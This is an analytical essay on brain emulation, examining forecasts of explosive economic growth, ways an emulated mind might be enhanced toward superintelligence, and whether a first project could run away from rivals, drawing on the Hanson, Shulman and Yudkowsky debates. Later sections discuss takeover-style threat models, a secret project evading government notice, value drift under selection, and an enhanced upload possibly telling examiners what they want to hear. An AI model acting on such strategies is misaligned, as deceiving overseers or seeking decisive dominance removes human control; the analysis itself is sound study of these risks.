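Hanson gets the much faster figure from history, dividing the past two million years into three growth modes. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each change of mode sped up growth by a factor of about 60 to 250. If another change followed the same pattern, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, the world economy would double in a week to a month.

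His arithmetic is slightly off. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. The shorter times are closer to those in a paper he had written eight years earlier, which starts from a faster underlying rate of industrial growth. Small differences in doubling time make an absurdly large difference to the result:

| Doubling time | Size of the economy after a year, starting from 1 |
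|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 |
| Three months | 16 |
| One month | 4,096 |
| Three weeks | About 170,000 |
| One week | About 4.5 quadrillion |

By Hanson's count, the economy had doubled only ten times in the entire industrial era.

The earlier paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), offers a way to check how much anyone can learn from two transitions. It fits two kinds of model to estimates of world output. One adds up four exponential curves. The other, which Hanson prefers, uses three curves and allows old and new economies to help or replace each other, so that a transition can be gradual or abrupt. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent.

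The two models give different forecasts. With the preferred model, the economy's next doubling time is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier speed-up one assumes will repeat. With the simple sum, it is about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The forecasts differ because the simple sum splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, while the preferred model counts it as one, and the data barely favour either choice.

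Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the simple sum and 22-fold from his preferred model. The preferred model's estimate of the underlying industrial doubling time was much steadier than the simple sum's, at 6.4 years from the data up to 1900 and 6.3 years from the full set.

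But that 6.3 years is itself a forecast, since the world economy has never doubled so quickly. In the preferred model, the new way of growing catches up with the old one in 2020, when the combined growth rate implies that output doubles about every 12.5 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts one doubling between 2000 and 2019. The comparison is rough because he and Hanson use different estimates of output, but it doesn't suggest that the economy is speeding up as the model predicts.

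The oldest numbers are hardly measurements. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relies on two population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. His sample has only two economic transitions, and for the one to farming, the earlier growth rate is based on very little data. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman said the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may be no more useful than verbal argument.

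Roodman's own model is hyperbolic, with no separate growth modes. He assumes that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, because more people and more wealth produce more inventions that everybody can use. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, he writes this as

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B, by his preferred estimate, is 0.55. Each doubling then takes only about 68 percent as long as the one before. On a graph of this kind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to gentle undulations around a line. Projected output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, which Roodman says collides with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests.

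If Roodman is right, there were no distinct jumps in growth from which to predict the size of the next one. Hanson cites archaeological evidence for his view, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than researchers had thought and signs of early precursors of farming villages. His view requires the shift to farming to have been gradual, like the later shift to industry. But gradual change fits a continuously rising curve just as well.

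The historical argument also provides no cause for another acceleration, only an estimate of its size if one happens. The case for emulation as the cause has to come from the economics of copying. Hanson was more cautious than his readers may have realised. The magazine's opening has him expecting a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he complained on his blog that this was a bit too bold. He said his last draft had claimed only that such a change may come and may be just as dramatic.

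### The Age of Em and Bryan Caplan

*The Age of Em* (2016) describes what life would be like after such a change. Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. Most ems are copies of the few hundred people best suited to the work, and they live in a handful of dense cities. An em has to retire to a slower, cheaper speed after about a subjective century of useful work, which takes five weeks at a thousand times human speed. Ordinary humans all retire at the start and live on their investments. The era may last only a year or two, and Hanson doesn't claim to know what would follow.

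If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 17 million times larger after two years. When readers asked what it would be producing, Hanson answered in a comment that an em economy mostly makes what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Growth would mainly mean more ems and more equipment to run them. Retired humans would have a claim on part of that output, but they would not consume 17 million times as much.

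Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book harshly for Econlib. He called monthly doubling its "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

Caplan found some superficial appeal in Hanson's argument about machines that make machines. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. But if it took a hundred times as long, the printer would need about ten months. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find a site, lay power lines and obtain raw materials.

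Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that someone could have raised the same objection before farming or industry. He argued that obstacles delayed those changes too, but people eventually overcame them. They would have a strong incentive to do so again if success might let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that even if ems existed, one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of this happening.

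Neither man derives his probability from a model of the obstacles. Hanson is right that earlier obstacles gave way, but the transition to industry took centuries and the one to farming took millennia. For the next transition to take only a few years, the delays would have to shrink along with everything else. A planning dispute that now takes years could be over in days if the regulators and lawyers were fast ems, but delays that come from chemistry or the growth of living things wouldn't shrink at all. The waiting-time calculation applies to a whole economy as much as to a research project.

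Much of the rest of their argument was about obedience. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, motivating them with threats of pain or death. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built the bomb quickly. Hanson replies that pain seems to motivate workers only in the most routine physical jobs, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) objected that some of Hanson's statements about past slavery were wrong.

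The dispute affects most of the social detail in the book. Caplan estimated that at least 90 percent of it was wrong if he was right about obedience, and lowered this to 80 percent after checking five random pages. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same quotations and put the figure at 63 percent, or 31 percent excluding the disagreements about robot-like ems. But obedience has little to do with the pace of change. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson lists low wages and fast growth among the forecasts that don't depend on it. A slave owner would have even more reason than a lender to make copies, because the copies couldn't refuse.

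### What would hold growth back

Economists who model AI have reached similar conclusions without assuming brain scans. In ordinary growth models, people can build more machines but can't build more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Tom Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, finds that the models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Uploads would create the same feedback if their work paid for more copies.

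Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a knife-edge. Let K stand for everything people can make more of, including copied workers, and let output be A × K^α, where A is the level of technology. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output, and nothing wears out, K grows at the rate

s × A × K^(α − 1)

When α is exactly 1, growth is steady. Above 1 it accelerates towards infinity, and below 1 it keeps slowing down. The objection is correct about the very long run, but the slowdown can take a long time to matter. If α is 0.9, the growth rate halves only after K has grown a thousandfold. If α is 0.5, the same expansion cuts the growth rate to about 3 percent of what it was. An economy with α slightly below 1 can therefore still have a very large boom, provided that the inputs nobody can multiply, such as land, don't matter too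 much.

People also have to choose to invest. Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner* that in normal times the return on investment stays near the rate that persuades people to put off spending. A technology would have to raise returns greatly to push the economy into a faster mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. Cheap copies of skilled workers might raise returns that much if there were enough for them to work on and enough power to run them.

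Power is a harder limit than the formula implies, because an upload can't substitute anything else for electricity. If a million of Hanson's very efficient uploads, at 16 watts each, doubled in number every month, their power use would rise from 16 megawatts to about 66 gigawatts after a year. After two years they would need roughly 270 terawatts, more than ten times all the power humanity uses now. A commenter on Hanson's blog calculated that monthly doubling would let uploads surround the sun with solar cells in about two years, but he had to assume that they could move material through space much faster than today's rockets can.

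## Whether an emulated mind could be made more intelligent

Each copy of an upload would think about as well as its donor, no matter how many copies the power supply allows or how fast they run. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires uploads that think better than any donor and are also better at producing the next generation of uploads.

### From a working emulation to superintelligence

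Chalmers divides the argument into three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+ (more intelligent than any human), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (superintelligence). He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

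One of Chalmers's arguments for his first premise, that there will be AI, is about emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI. He supports the first step by pointing out that every other organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws, and the second by arguing that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as you like. The third is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The weakest part of the argument is "before long", since a simulation can be possible in principle and still take far too much computing power to run.

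The mathematician Roger Penrose holds that no computer program could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that aren't algorithmic. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. That reply would preserve the conclusion about AI, but it would give less support to the idea that an emulated mind could be enhanced. An unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly, so a mind that depended on such states might be impossible to save, duplicate or restore after a failed experiment.

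The second premise is more of a problem for emulation. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction doesn't, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulation seems to be like reproduction in this respect, since a more accurate model of a contract lawyer wouldn't be more intelligent than the lawyer.

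According to a report in The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in a talk that emulation is not an extendible method. In his paper, he says only that it isn't obviously one. Even if it isn't, the premise holds if emulation soon leads to another method that is extendible, and he thinks it probably would. Emulated researchers could work faster or in large groups, engineers could modify emulated brains, and experiments on those brains could show how thinking works.

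The last step, from AI+ to AI++ (superintelligence), rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which has to hold only until that step is complete, and only for some class of machines. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, reaching it takes 49 generations. With uploads, the class would have to consist of minds whose extra intelligence made them better at enhancing uploads, and not only at other tasks, such as remembering contracts.

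Chalmers also compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separates someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. This is good evidence that small differences between brains can matter a great deal, but it doesn't indicate how to turn an average brain into one like Turing's.

### Does making a mind cheaper require understanding it?

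In November 2008 Hanson described on his blog how companies would reduce the cost of the first emulations. They would try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily before progress became difficult. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted the exchange.

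Yudkowsky first thought that emulations were "nonrecursive". They would be people in silicon instead of carbon, and Hanson's scenario was "just more of the same but faster", which isn't an intelligence explosion. The predicted efficiency gains made him reconsider. He argued that anyone who could make upload software a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads insane could also upgrade the uploads. He doubted that gains this large were possible unless engineers understood the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He wrote that claiming to make an emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how the bird works is a much stronger claim than claiming to emulate the whole bird.

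Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that the reductions in computing power would come from removing the excess. Suppose the first model divides every neuron into tiny compartments, tracks many chemicals in each and updates them all at very short intervals. If engineers find that it behaves the same with a tenth of the compartments, a tenth of the chemicals and intervals ten times as long, they can run it on about a thousandth of the computing power without learning anything about how the person thinks.

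Engineers already do something similar with the neural networks behind language models. They often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 and check that the network's answers hardly change. They don't need to know what the parameters mean to do this, and they don't learn from it how to make the network more capable.

Reducing the computation an emulation needs is also easier to test than making it more intelligent. Engineers can give the original and the reduced version the same problems and reject a shortcut if the answers differ by more than normal noise. They can't test a more intelligent version this way, because they don't have a mind that already thinks the way they want.

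Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for later savings. Once engineers have removed the unnecessary detail, they can save much more only by replacing whole circuits with simpler programs that do the same job. To do that, they have to know what each circuit does, and someone who knows how a memory circuit works may well see how to make it hold more. So the first thousandfold saving probably wouldn't let anyone upgrade uploads, but a second might. Even from the start, though, a laboratory that can alter a copy, run it and check its sanity could use the same procedure to look for improvements, even if it couldn't explain the ones it found.

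### More neurons and different chemistry

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists better mental algorithms, new mental modules and changed motivation as ways for a digital mind to improve itself. A cruder idea is to add neurons, since an upload's brain doesn't have to fit inside a skull. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) considers a biological version, in which laboratory-grown brain tissue (organoids) supplements a living brain. The new tissue's processing capacity adds to the brain's own, and the total has effectively no upper limit given good enough engineering.

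Adding neurons to an emulated brain wouldn't necessarily make it more intelligent. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. To add neurons usefully, engineers would have to know which parts of the brain limit its thinking and how to connect new neurons to existing ones.

Engineers could instead let the emulated brain connect the new cells by learning, as a child's brain does. This requires less knowledge but more time, though at a thousand times human speed, twenty years of learning would take about a week. An adult donor's brain may not be flexible enough to make much use of the extra cells. Engineers could try to restore its flexibility by changing the rules by which synapses learn, but that might damage what the donor already knows. Badly connected neurons might also cause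 seizures. To find out whether the extra neurons had helped, the laboratory would need to give an unaltered copy the same twenty years of education and compare the two.

Adjusting the existing brain is simpler. The model contains numbers for how strongly each chemical messenger acts, how readily each kind of neuron fires and how quickly synapses change with experience. Technicians could raise or lower these without redesigning anything, using the known effects of drugs to decide where to start. They could run two copies from the same saved state, alter only one and give both the same problems, which would be a better-controlled test than any trial on living people.

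Yudkowsky thinks that modifying a brain would be difficult without superhuman intelligence. One reason is that a single chemical often has several functions. For example, drugs that imitate dopamine relieve the stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but they also cause some patients to gamble compulsively. A test of problem-solving could easily miss such a change. Yudkowsky imagines emulations of smart people that seem nice at first, then all slowly go insane in the same way.

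A laboratory can undo a harmful change to an upload by restoring a saved copy, but only after somebody notices the harm. If a change takes ten subjective years to drive an upload insane, the laboratory must run at least one copy for ten subjective years to find this out before it sells the rest.

Evolution could adjust most of these settings too, which is a reason not to expect a large gain from any one of them. But evolution was subject to limits that wouldn't apply to an upload. A change that made our ancestors more intelligent but doubled the food their brains needed might have starved them, whereas an upload would just need more electricity. It would therefore make sense for engineers to look first for improvements that these limits ruled out.

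Finding improvements gets harder when several settings have to change together. Twenty settings with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. The human brain might also be at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one small change would probably improve it. Designers could also try a very different design that looked better, but recognising one would require understanding that the makers of an upload may not have.

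### Breeding better minds

Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked, and Chalmers suggests that people could produce intelligence much faster with artificial evolution. A laboratory could make many copies of an upload, alter each one at random, test them, keep the best and repeat the process. Its staff wouldn't need to know why a change worked, but they would need to know how to make changes that weren't all disastrous and how to measure the traits they wanted.

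*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) offers some evidence from ordinary software. It uses a benchmark of programming tasks to study AI agents that edit their own code. In one experiment, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, but the effects of individual edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after allowing for measurement noise. If one agent scored ten points higher than another, its offspring scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Under these conditions, selection can raise scores over generations even if the edits are no better than random, although other explanations are possible.

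Random changes to a brain would probably do harm more often than these edits did. Suppose an alteration lowers an upload's score on a reasoning test by 3 points on average, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing each copy takes one subjective year and costs $15,000, the same as running the contract lawyer's copy for a year in the earlier example. The table gives the expected result for the best copy, both in this case and if alterations did less harm on average.

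| Altered copies | Cost of testing | Best copy, if the average loss is 3 points | Best copy, if the average loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150,000 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | $1.5 million | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 1,000 | $15 million | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | $15 billion | +1.9 | +3.9 |

With a hundred copies and an average loss of 3 points, even the best copy is worse than the original. With the same average loss, the best of a million copies gains 1.9 points, but a laboratory could get nearly as much from a hundred copies if it knew how to avoid the most harmful changes. Making more copies therefore only partly makes up for not knowing which changes to avoid. These figures also assume a perfect test, whereas in practice some of the best copy's score would be due to luck.

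The choice of test matters too, because intelligence may not be a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence, or g. Others regard g as a statistical artefact. Chalmers warns that abilities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in artificial systems. A laboratory that selected the best puzzle-solvers for enough generations might end up with uploads that were superb at puzzles but no better than the donor at neuroscience.

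To get an intelligence explosion, the laboratory would have to select for skill at improving uploads. The most reliable test would be to let each candidate try it for a few years, which would raise the cost in every row of the table.

Blind selection also lacks the feedback in Good's argument. If a laboratory only makes random changes and keeps the best upload, the intelligence of the person in charge hardly matters. The uploads become more intelligent, but there is no reason for later generations to improve faster than earlier ones. An explosion could start only once the selected uploads were able to choose better changes or invent a better method.

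### Changed values and damaged minds

Selecting uploads by test score favors any trait that raises the score, which may include obsessiveness or a willingness to cheat. An upload's values could therefore change even if nobody edited them. Chalmers finds emulations less worrying than other AI because they would have familiar human values, but those values might not survive many rounds of selection. If values could be measured and each generation kept 99 percent of the previous one's, about 61 percent would remain after 49 generations.

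Values could also drift without anyone altering a brain, since people already differ in how they feel about being copied. In his 1994 Extropy article *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson predicted that fast and cheap copying might make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short, because those who felt that way would make more copies. Suppose the number of uploads doubles every month, except that one in a thousand copies itself twice as often. After ten months, the descendants of the faster copiers would make up just over half the population. This selection would make uploads more intelligent only if the intelligent ones also made more copies.

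In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that evolution always reduces a mind's implicit goal to persistence. He expects that a sufficiently advanced AI without evolutionary pressure would learn to change its own goals, simplify them and become inert. His claim about evolution seems too strong, since humans evolved and many use contraception. But an upload that could edit its own motivation might well choose to be content with doing nothing. In a competitive world, copies that didn't make that change would soon outnumber it.

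Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, suggested a way to keep uploads' values stable. The project would regularly return its uploads to saved states, and earlier versions would test how learning and modification had affected later ones. They could run destructive tests on copies or inspect their digital brains directly. This should work fairly well for unaltered workers. But restoring an enhanced upload to its old state would remove the enhancement, so the project would have to save a new state and decide whether to trust the enhanced version. The examiners would then be less intelligent than the upload they were testing, which might know what they wanted to hear.

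Most failed experiments would never get that far. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an emulation that a company bases on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is barely coherent. After the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, it still resembles dreaming or psychosis. Even later, her performance drops drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Emma is fictional, but a laboratory that altered a thousand copies of a person at random could expect to create some minds like hers.

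Yudkowsky called Hanson's cost-cutting process "completely unethical" and complained that an economist should at least mention it when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson said he didn't find it obviously unethical to experiment on a willing emulation, or on oneself. But the original's consent may not make it ethical to damage a copy, which has to live with the result and may be unable to ask anyone to stop.

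These scruples could slow the change, because selection needs many trials. Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people don't want one or actively stop it. A ban on harmful experiments might leave only the slower methods. If some laboratories ignored the ban, their staff and volunteers would tend to be people who didn't mind creating damaged minds, and the enhanced uploads would start with those people's values.

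### Added software and designed AI

A laboratory could also connect the emulated brain to other programs without changing the brain itself. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes tools that help a person get the right answer from enhancements that improve the person's own abilities. A calculator helps with multiplication but doesn't make its user better at mathematics. Chalmers would count a person and the attached technology as one system, which could be AI+ if it were intelligent enough.

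Chalmers's way of counting is more useful for judging the pace of change, because it doesn't matter which part of the system designs a better mind as long as the whole system can. But a living engineer can also use a calculator, so the upload gains an advantage only if a direct connection is much better than a screen and keyboard.

To build that connection, engineers would need to translate between the program's data and the brain's signals. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the related problem of connecting an emulation to an unfamiliar body. They report the argument that the brain's orderly maps of the senses and movements offer a plausible place to connect, provided that the emulated brain can adapt. If so, an upload might learn to use a new program much as people learn to use a new tool. A direct link to deeper parts of the brain might be faster, but engineers would have to know what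 the signals there mean.

Added software is easy to test, since the laboratory can switch it off and see whether performance falls. It is also less likely to damage the mind, although the upload might come to depend on it. However, if the software does nearly all of the thinking, the system is mostly a designed AI, and its performance shows little about uploads.

The last route is to study emulations and use the findings to design an AI. Researchers could record every cell in an emulated brain, pause it, change one connection and run the same moment again, none of which is possible with a living brain. This route makes the best use of an emulation's unusual properties, but it also requires the most understanding, because researchers have to work out general principles of thought and write a new program based on them.

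Shulman thought fast uploads could build a superhuman AI. He asked Hanson to imagine spending a hundred years on the relevant research in eight hours, which requires running about 110,000 times as fast as a human, and then splitting into a million copies that each work a thousand times as fast as a human. He asked whether the copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month, in which time they would do 83 million subjective years of work. Hanson's experience in AI research led him to expect that reorganising minds would be very hard, but he allowed that an enormously wealthy society of emulations might manage it. Neither had any way to estimate how many years of work the problem needs.

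If the uploads succeeded, the new AI would be extendible in Chalmers's sense, since its designers would understand the program and could improve it. They could test it on the same problems as the uploads. But they would have to give it suitable values.

The same knowledge might become available before the first upload. Scientists will probably have to scan and model many smaller pieces of brain before they can emulate a whole one, and AI developers could use what those scientists learn. If developers learned enough from partial emulations to build human-level AI, they could build it years before anyone completed a human emulation.

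## Whether the first successful project could run away from the rest

Suppose a human emulation does come first, and one project completes it before any other. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) describes debating Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street about how far such a lead could go. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

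They had been arguing about this since 2008. Hanson's main opponent on emulations was Carl Shulman, and most of their exchange took place in blog posts and comments over a few days that November.

### Hanson's crowded race

Hanson thought dozens of groups would try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He expected most to fail within a decade and the rest to learn from the failed groups' mistakes. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the rivals to use much the same approach as the winner, and the winner to be at most about a year ahead.

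Whether the first successful project could pull far ahead depends on how easily its rivals can copy it. If fifty groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent, and in roughly three-quarters of those cases only one does. The others will be close behind only if they can find out what the successful group did differently.

The winner would then try to make its emulations cheaper. It would start selling them when they cost much less than the wages of some profession, but it might take months or years to get regulatory approval and persuade customers. Selling would also leak information. So the first group to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations or to make them very cheap. Hanson allowed that the leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But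 he didn't see how anyone could take over the world, and he expected the economy to settle into a faster but steady rate of growth.

He pointed to Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, who saw early on that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart was right and foresaw the broad features of later tools, but he couldn't turn that foresight into success for his own team.

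### Shulman's copied engineers

Shulman replied on the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He focused on the point when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper to run than a human engineer is to hire. Until then, the project needs thousands of skilled people, who are scarce and take time to train. Afterwards, it can copy its best engineer, run the copy at high speed while it learns what it doesn't know, and then copy the result many times. Only the supply of hardware limits how many researchers the project has.

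He thought a government that learned of such a project would take it over and could give it much of the country's computing capacity. A project that stayed hidden could have fast emulations produce music, games and books and sell the work online through an existing company, or it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. To prove its claims, it could offer to immediately write a complex original text on any subject.

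Shulman described the feedback using three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h × e researchers, and knowledge grows at the rate

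ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify how efficiency, e, depends on total past research, s. A simple choice is to make e proportional to s^a. The returns exponent, a, is then the number of times e doubles when s doubles.

Suppose a thousand people worked for ten years on the first affordable emulation, so that s starts at 10,000 researcher-years, and the project has enough hardware for a million copies. Even with no further improvement, the copies would do as much research every 3.65 days as the humans did in ten years. If the copies work on their own efficiency, the results depend heavily on a:

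| Gain in efficiency | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.3 days | 2.5 days | 1.1 days |
| 10 times | 66 days | 8.4 days | 2.5 days |
| 100 times | 2 years | 17 days | 3.3 days |
| 1,000 times | 20 years | 25 days | 3.5 days |

If a is 1, efficiency doubles every 2.5 days. If a is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If a is 2, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.65 days, so the formula must stop being true before then.

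More hardware makes all of this happen faster. With a thousand copies instead of a million, all the times in the table would be a thousand times as long, so efficiency would take about seven years to double if a is 1, and ten years to become infinite if a is 2. But whether growth slows down, stays steady or accelerates depends only on a.

In the model, steady doubling requires only that e be proportional to s, however much hardware there is. A different function e(s) is needed for each value of h only if the doubling time must stay the same. Ten times as much hardware makes steady doubling ten times as fast. If growth is slowing, the extra hardware makes it faster at every stage, but it still slows. Shulman's wording suggests otherwise. He wrote that steady doubling would require a different function for each value of h, and that ten times as much hardware would produce an immediate explosion.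 One reader was unsure how to interpret this and asked for equations.

An exception is a project whose hardware grows with its research. If the project's earnings let it buy hardware in proportion to e, the number of researchers grows as e², and an exponent of 0.5 is enough for steady doubling. But buying and installing machines takes much longer than copying software.

Shulman's practical point still holds after the correction. A project doesn't need accelerating growth to do something remarkable, at least if its researchers can work as the model assumes. With a million copies, efficiency rises 51-fold in the first year even if a is only 0.5.

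Whether a is slightly above or below 1 also matters less than Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction suggests. The threshold was sharp in the first reactor, where radiation doubled every two minutes when each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 more. In Shulman's model, though, a thousandfold gain takes 42 days if a is 0.9, 25 days if it is 1 and 17 days if it is 1.1. Whether a exceeds 1 determines what happens eventually, but the project might reach physical limits long before the difference became important.

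### What a year's lead is worth

A project can improve very quickly without running away from its rivals if they improve just as quickly a little later. Suppose a rival starts a year after the first project with the same hardware and learns nothing from the leader.

If a is 0.5, the leader is 51 times as efficient as the rival when the rival starts. A year later it is twice as efficient, and ten years after the leader started, it is 11 percent ahead. If a is 1, the ratio between them never shrinks. If a is 2, the leader reaches whatever limit exists within four days, before a rival that started even a week later could begin.

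The rival can catch up by using more hardware. If it has ten times as much as the leader, it repeats the leader's progress ten times as fast. It would then close a one-year lead about six weeks after starting, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it. In the model, a year's lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can also keep its rivals from getting more machines.

### Crowding and testing

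Shulman's equation, like Solomonoff's, assumes that a million researchers make progress a million times as fast as one. Economists often allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If that power is 0.5, a million researchers make progress only a thousand times as fast as one.

The same correction applies to the humans who built the first emulation. A thousand people working for ten years would count as about 316 years of uncrowded research, and a million copies would add a thousand such years each calendar year. If a equals 1, the first doubling in efficiency would take about three months instead of 2.5 days, and each later doubling would take about 41 percent longer than the one before.

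In a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Phil Trammell similarly argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites this report.

Uploads can avoid this problem in a way human researchers can't, because a project can use its hardware to run them faster instead of running more of them. Suppose it runs a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed rather than a million at human speed. It then has no more researchers than the original human team, but each does a thousand years of thinking in one year. The first doubling of efficiency takes three days. If the project also uses later savings to speed up the same thousand researchers, efficiency doubles every 2.5 days, as in the original model. This works only if the hardware can run a single emulation that fast. Early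 hardware may be unable to, because spreading a program across a thousand machines doesn't necessarily make it a thousand times faster.

Even fast researchers must wait for some experiments. Suppose each doubling in efficiency requires a month of tests. Ten doublings then take about ten months if a is 2 and about eleven if a is 1, so the difference between explosive and steady growth almost disappears. If a is 0.5, ten doublings still take about twenty years, because the research itself takes far longer than the tests.

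Software tests could take a month if they involved robot bodies or comparisons with living patients. Checking that a cheaper emulation stays sane needn't take long if the emulation is fast. Tests also use hardware that could otherwise run researchers. If nine-tenths of the machines were running tests, the project would have a tenth as many researchers, and the 2.5-day doubling would take 25 days.

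With monthly tests and *a* equal to 1 or 2, a year's lead would still make the leader roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as efficient as a rival that was just starting. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead therefore doesn't by itself support his conclusion that nobody would get far ahead. That conclusion also requires information to leak, or research to yield much less than these values of *a* imply.

### Selling, borrowing and leaking

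Hanson first replied to Shulman that an advantage in making emulations doesn't necessarily bring an advantage in making cheaper ones. Research can be funded from profits, but also with money from other sources.

Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its emulated researchers at cost, or "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that using them would still carry an opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer costs $15,000 a year to run and would rent for $200,000, a project that uses the engineer itself gives up $200,000 in rent, the same amount a rival would have to pay. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves, they would all join large cooperatives. In practice, conglomerates usually do better when broken up.

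His accounting is correct if the emulations are for rent, but Shulman's project keeps them to itself. The project loses revenue but gets research that nobody else can buy. It also loses less revenue than the $200,000 suggests, because renting out a million identical engineers would drive down the price. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only the results.

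Investors will accept secrecy only if they expect it to be worth more than early sales, and that depends on the returns to research. If efficiency doubles every few days, they lose little by waiting a month, and the project will be worth far more by then. If efficiency doubles every few years, they will want some sales, and Hanson's account of gradual commercialisation becomes more plausible.

The economist James Miller suggested that a lagging firm could borrow all the money it wants if investors expect it to make a profit in the long run, so the leader's higher earnings would give it no financial advantage. Shulman replied that this requires lenders who trust that they'll be repaid and a government that won't seize the technology when it hears about it. A lagging firm can use the money to buy more machines, but it can't buy the leader's head start or the machines the leader already controls.

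Information might spread even if nobody sold anything. Hanson thought that life gained such a large lead over nonliving matter, and humanity over other animals, because innovations could hardly pass between them. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, and their leads were much smaller. Shulman answered that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. That delay hardly matters in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but in his model with a = 1, efficiency would double about 36 times in three months.

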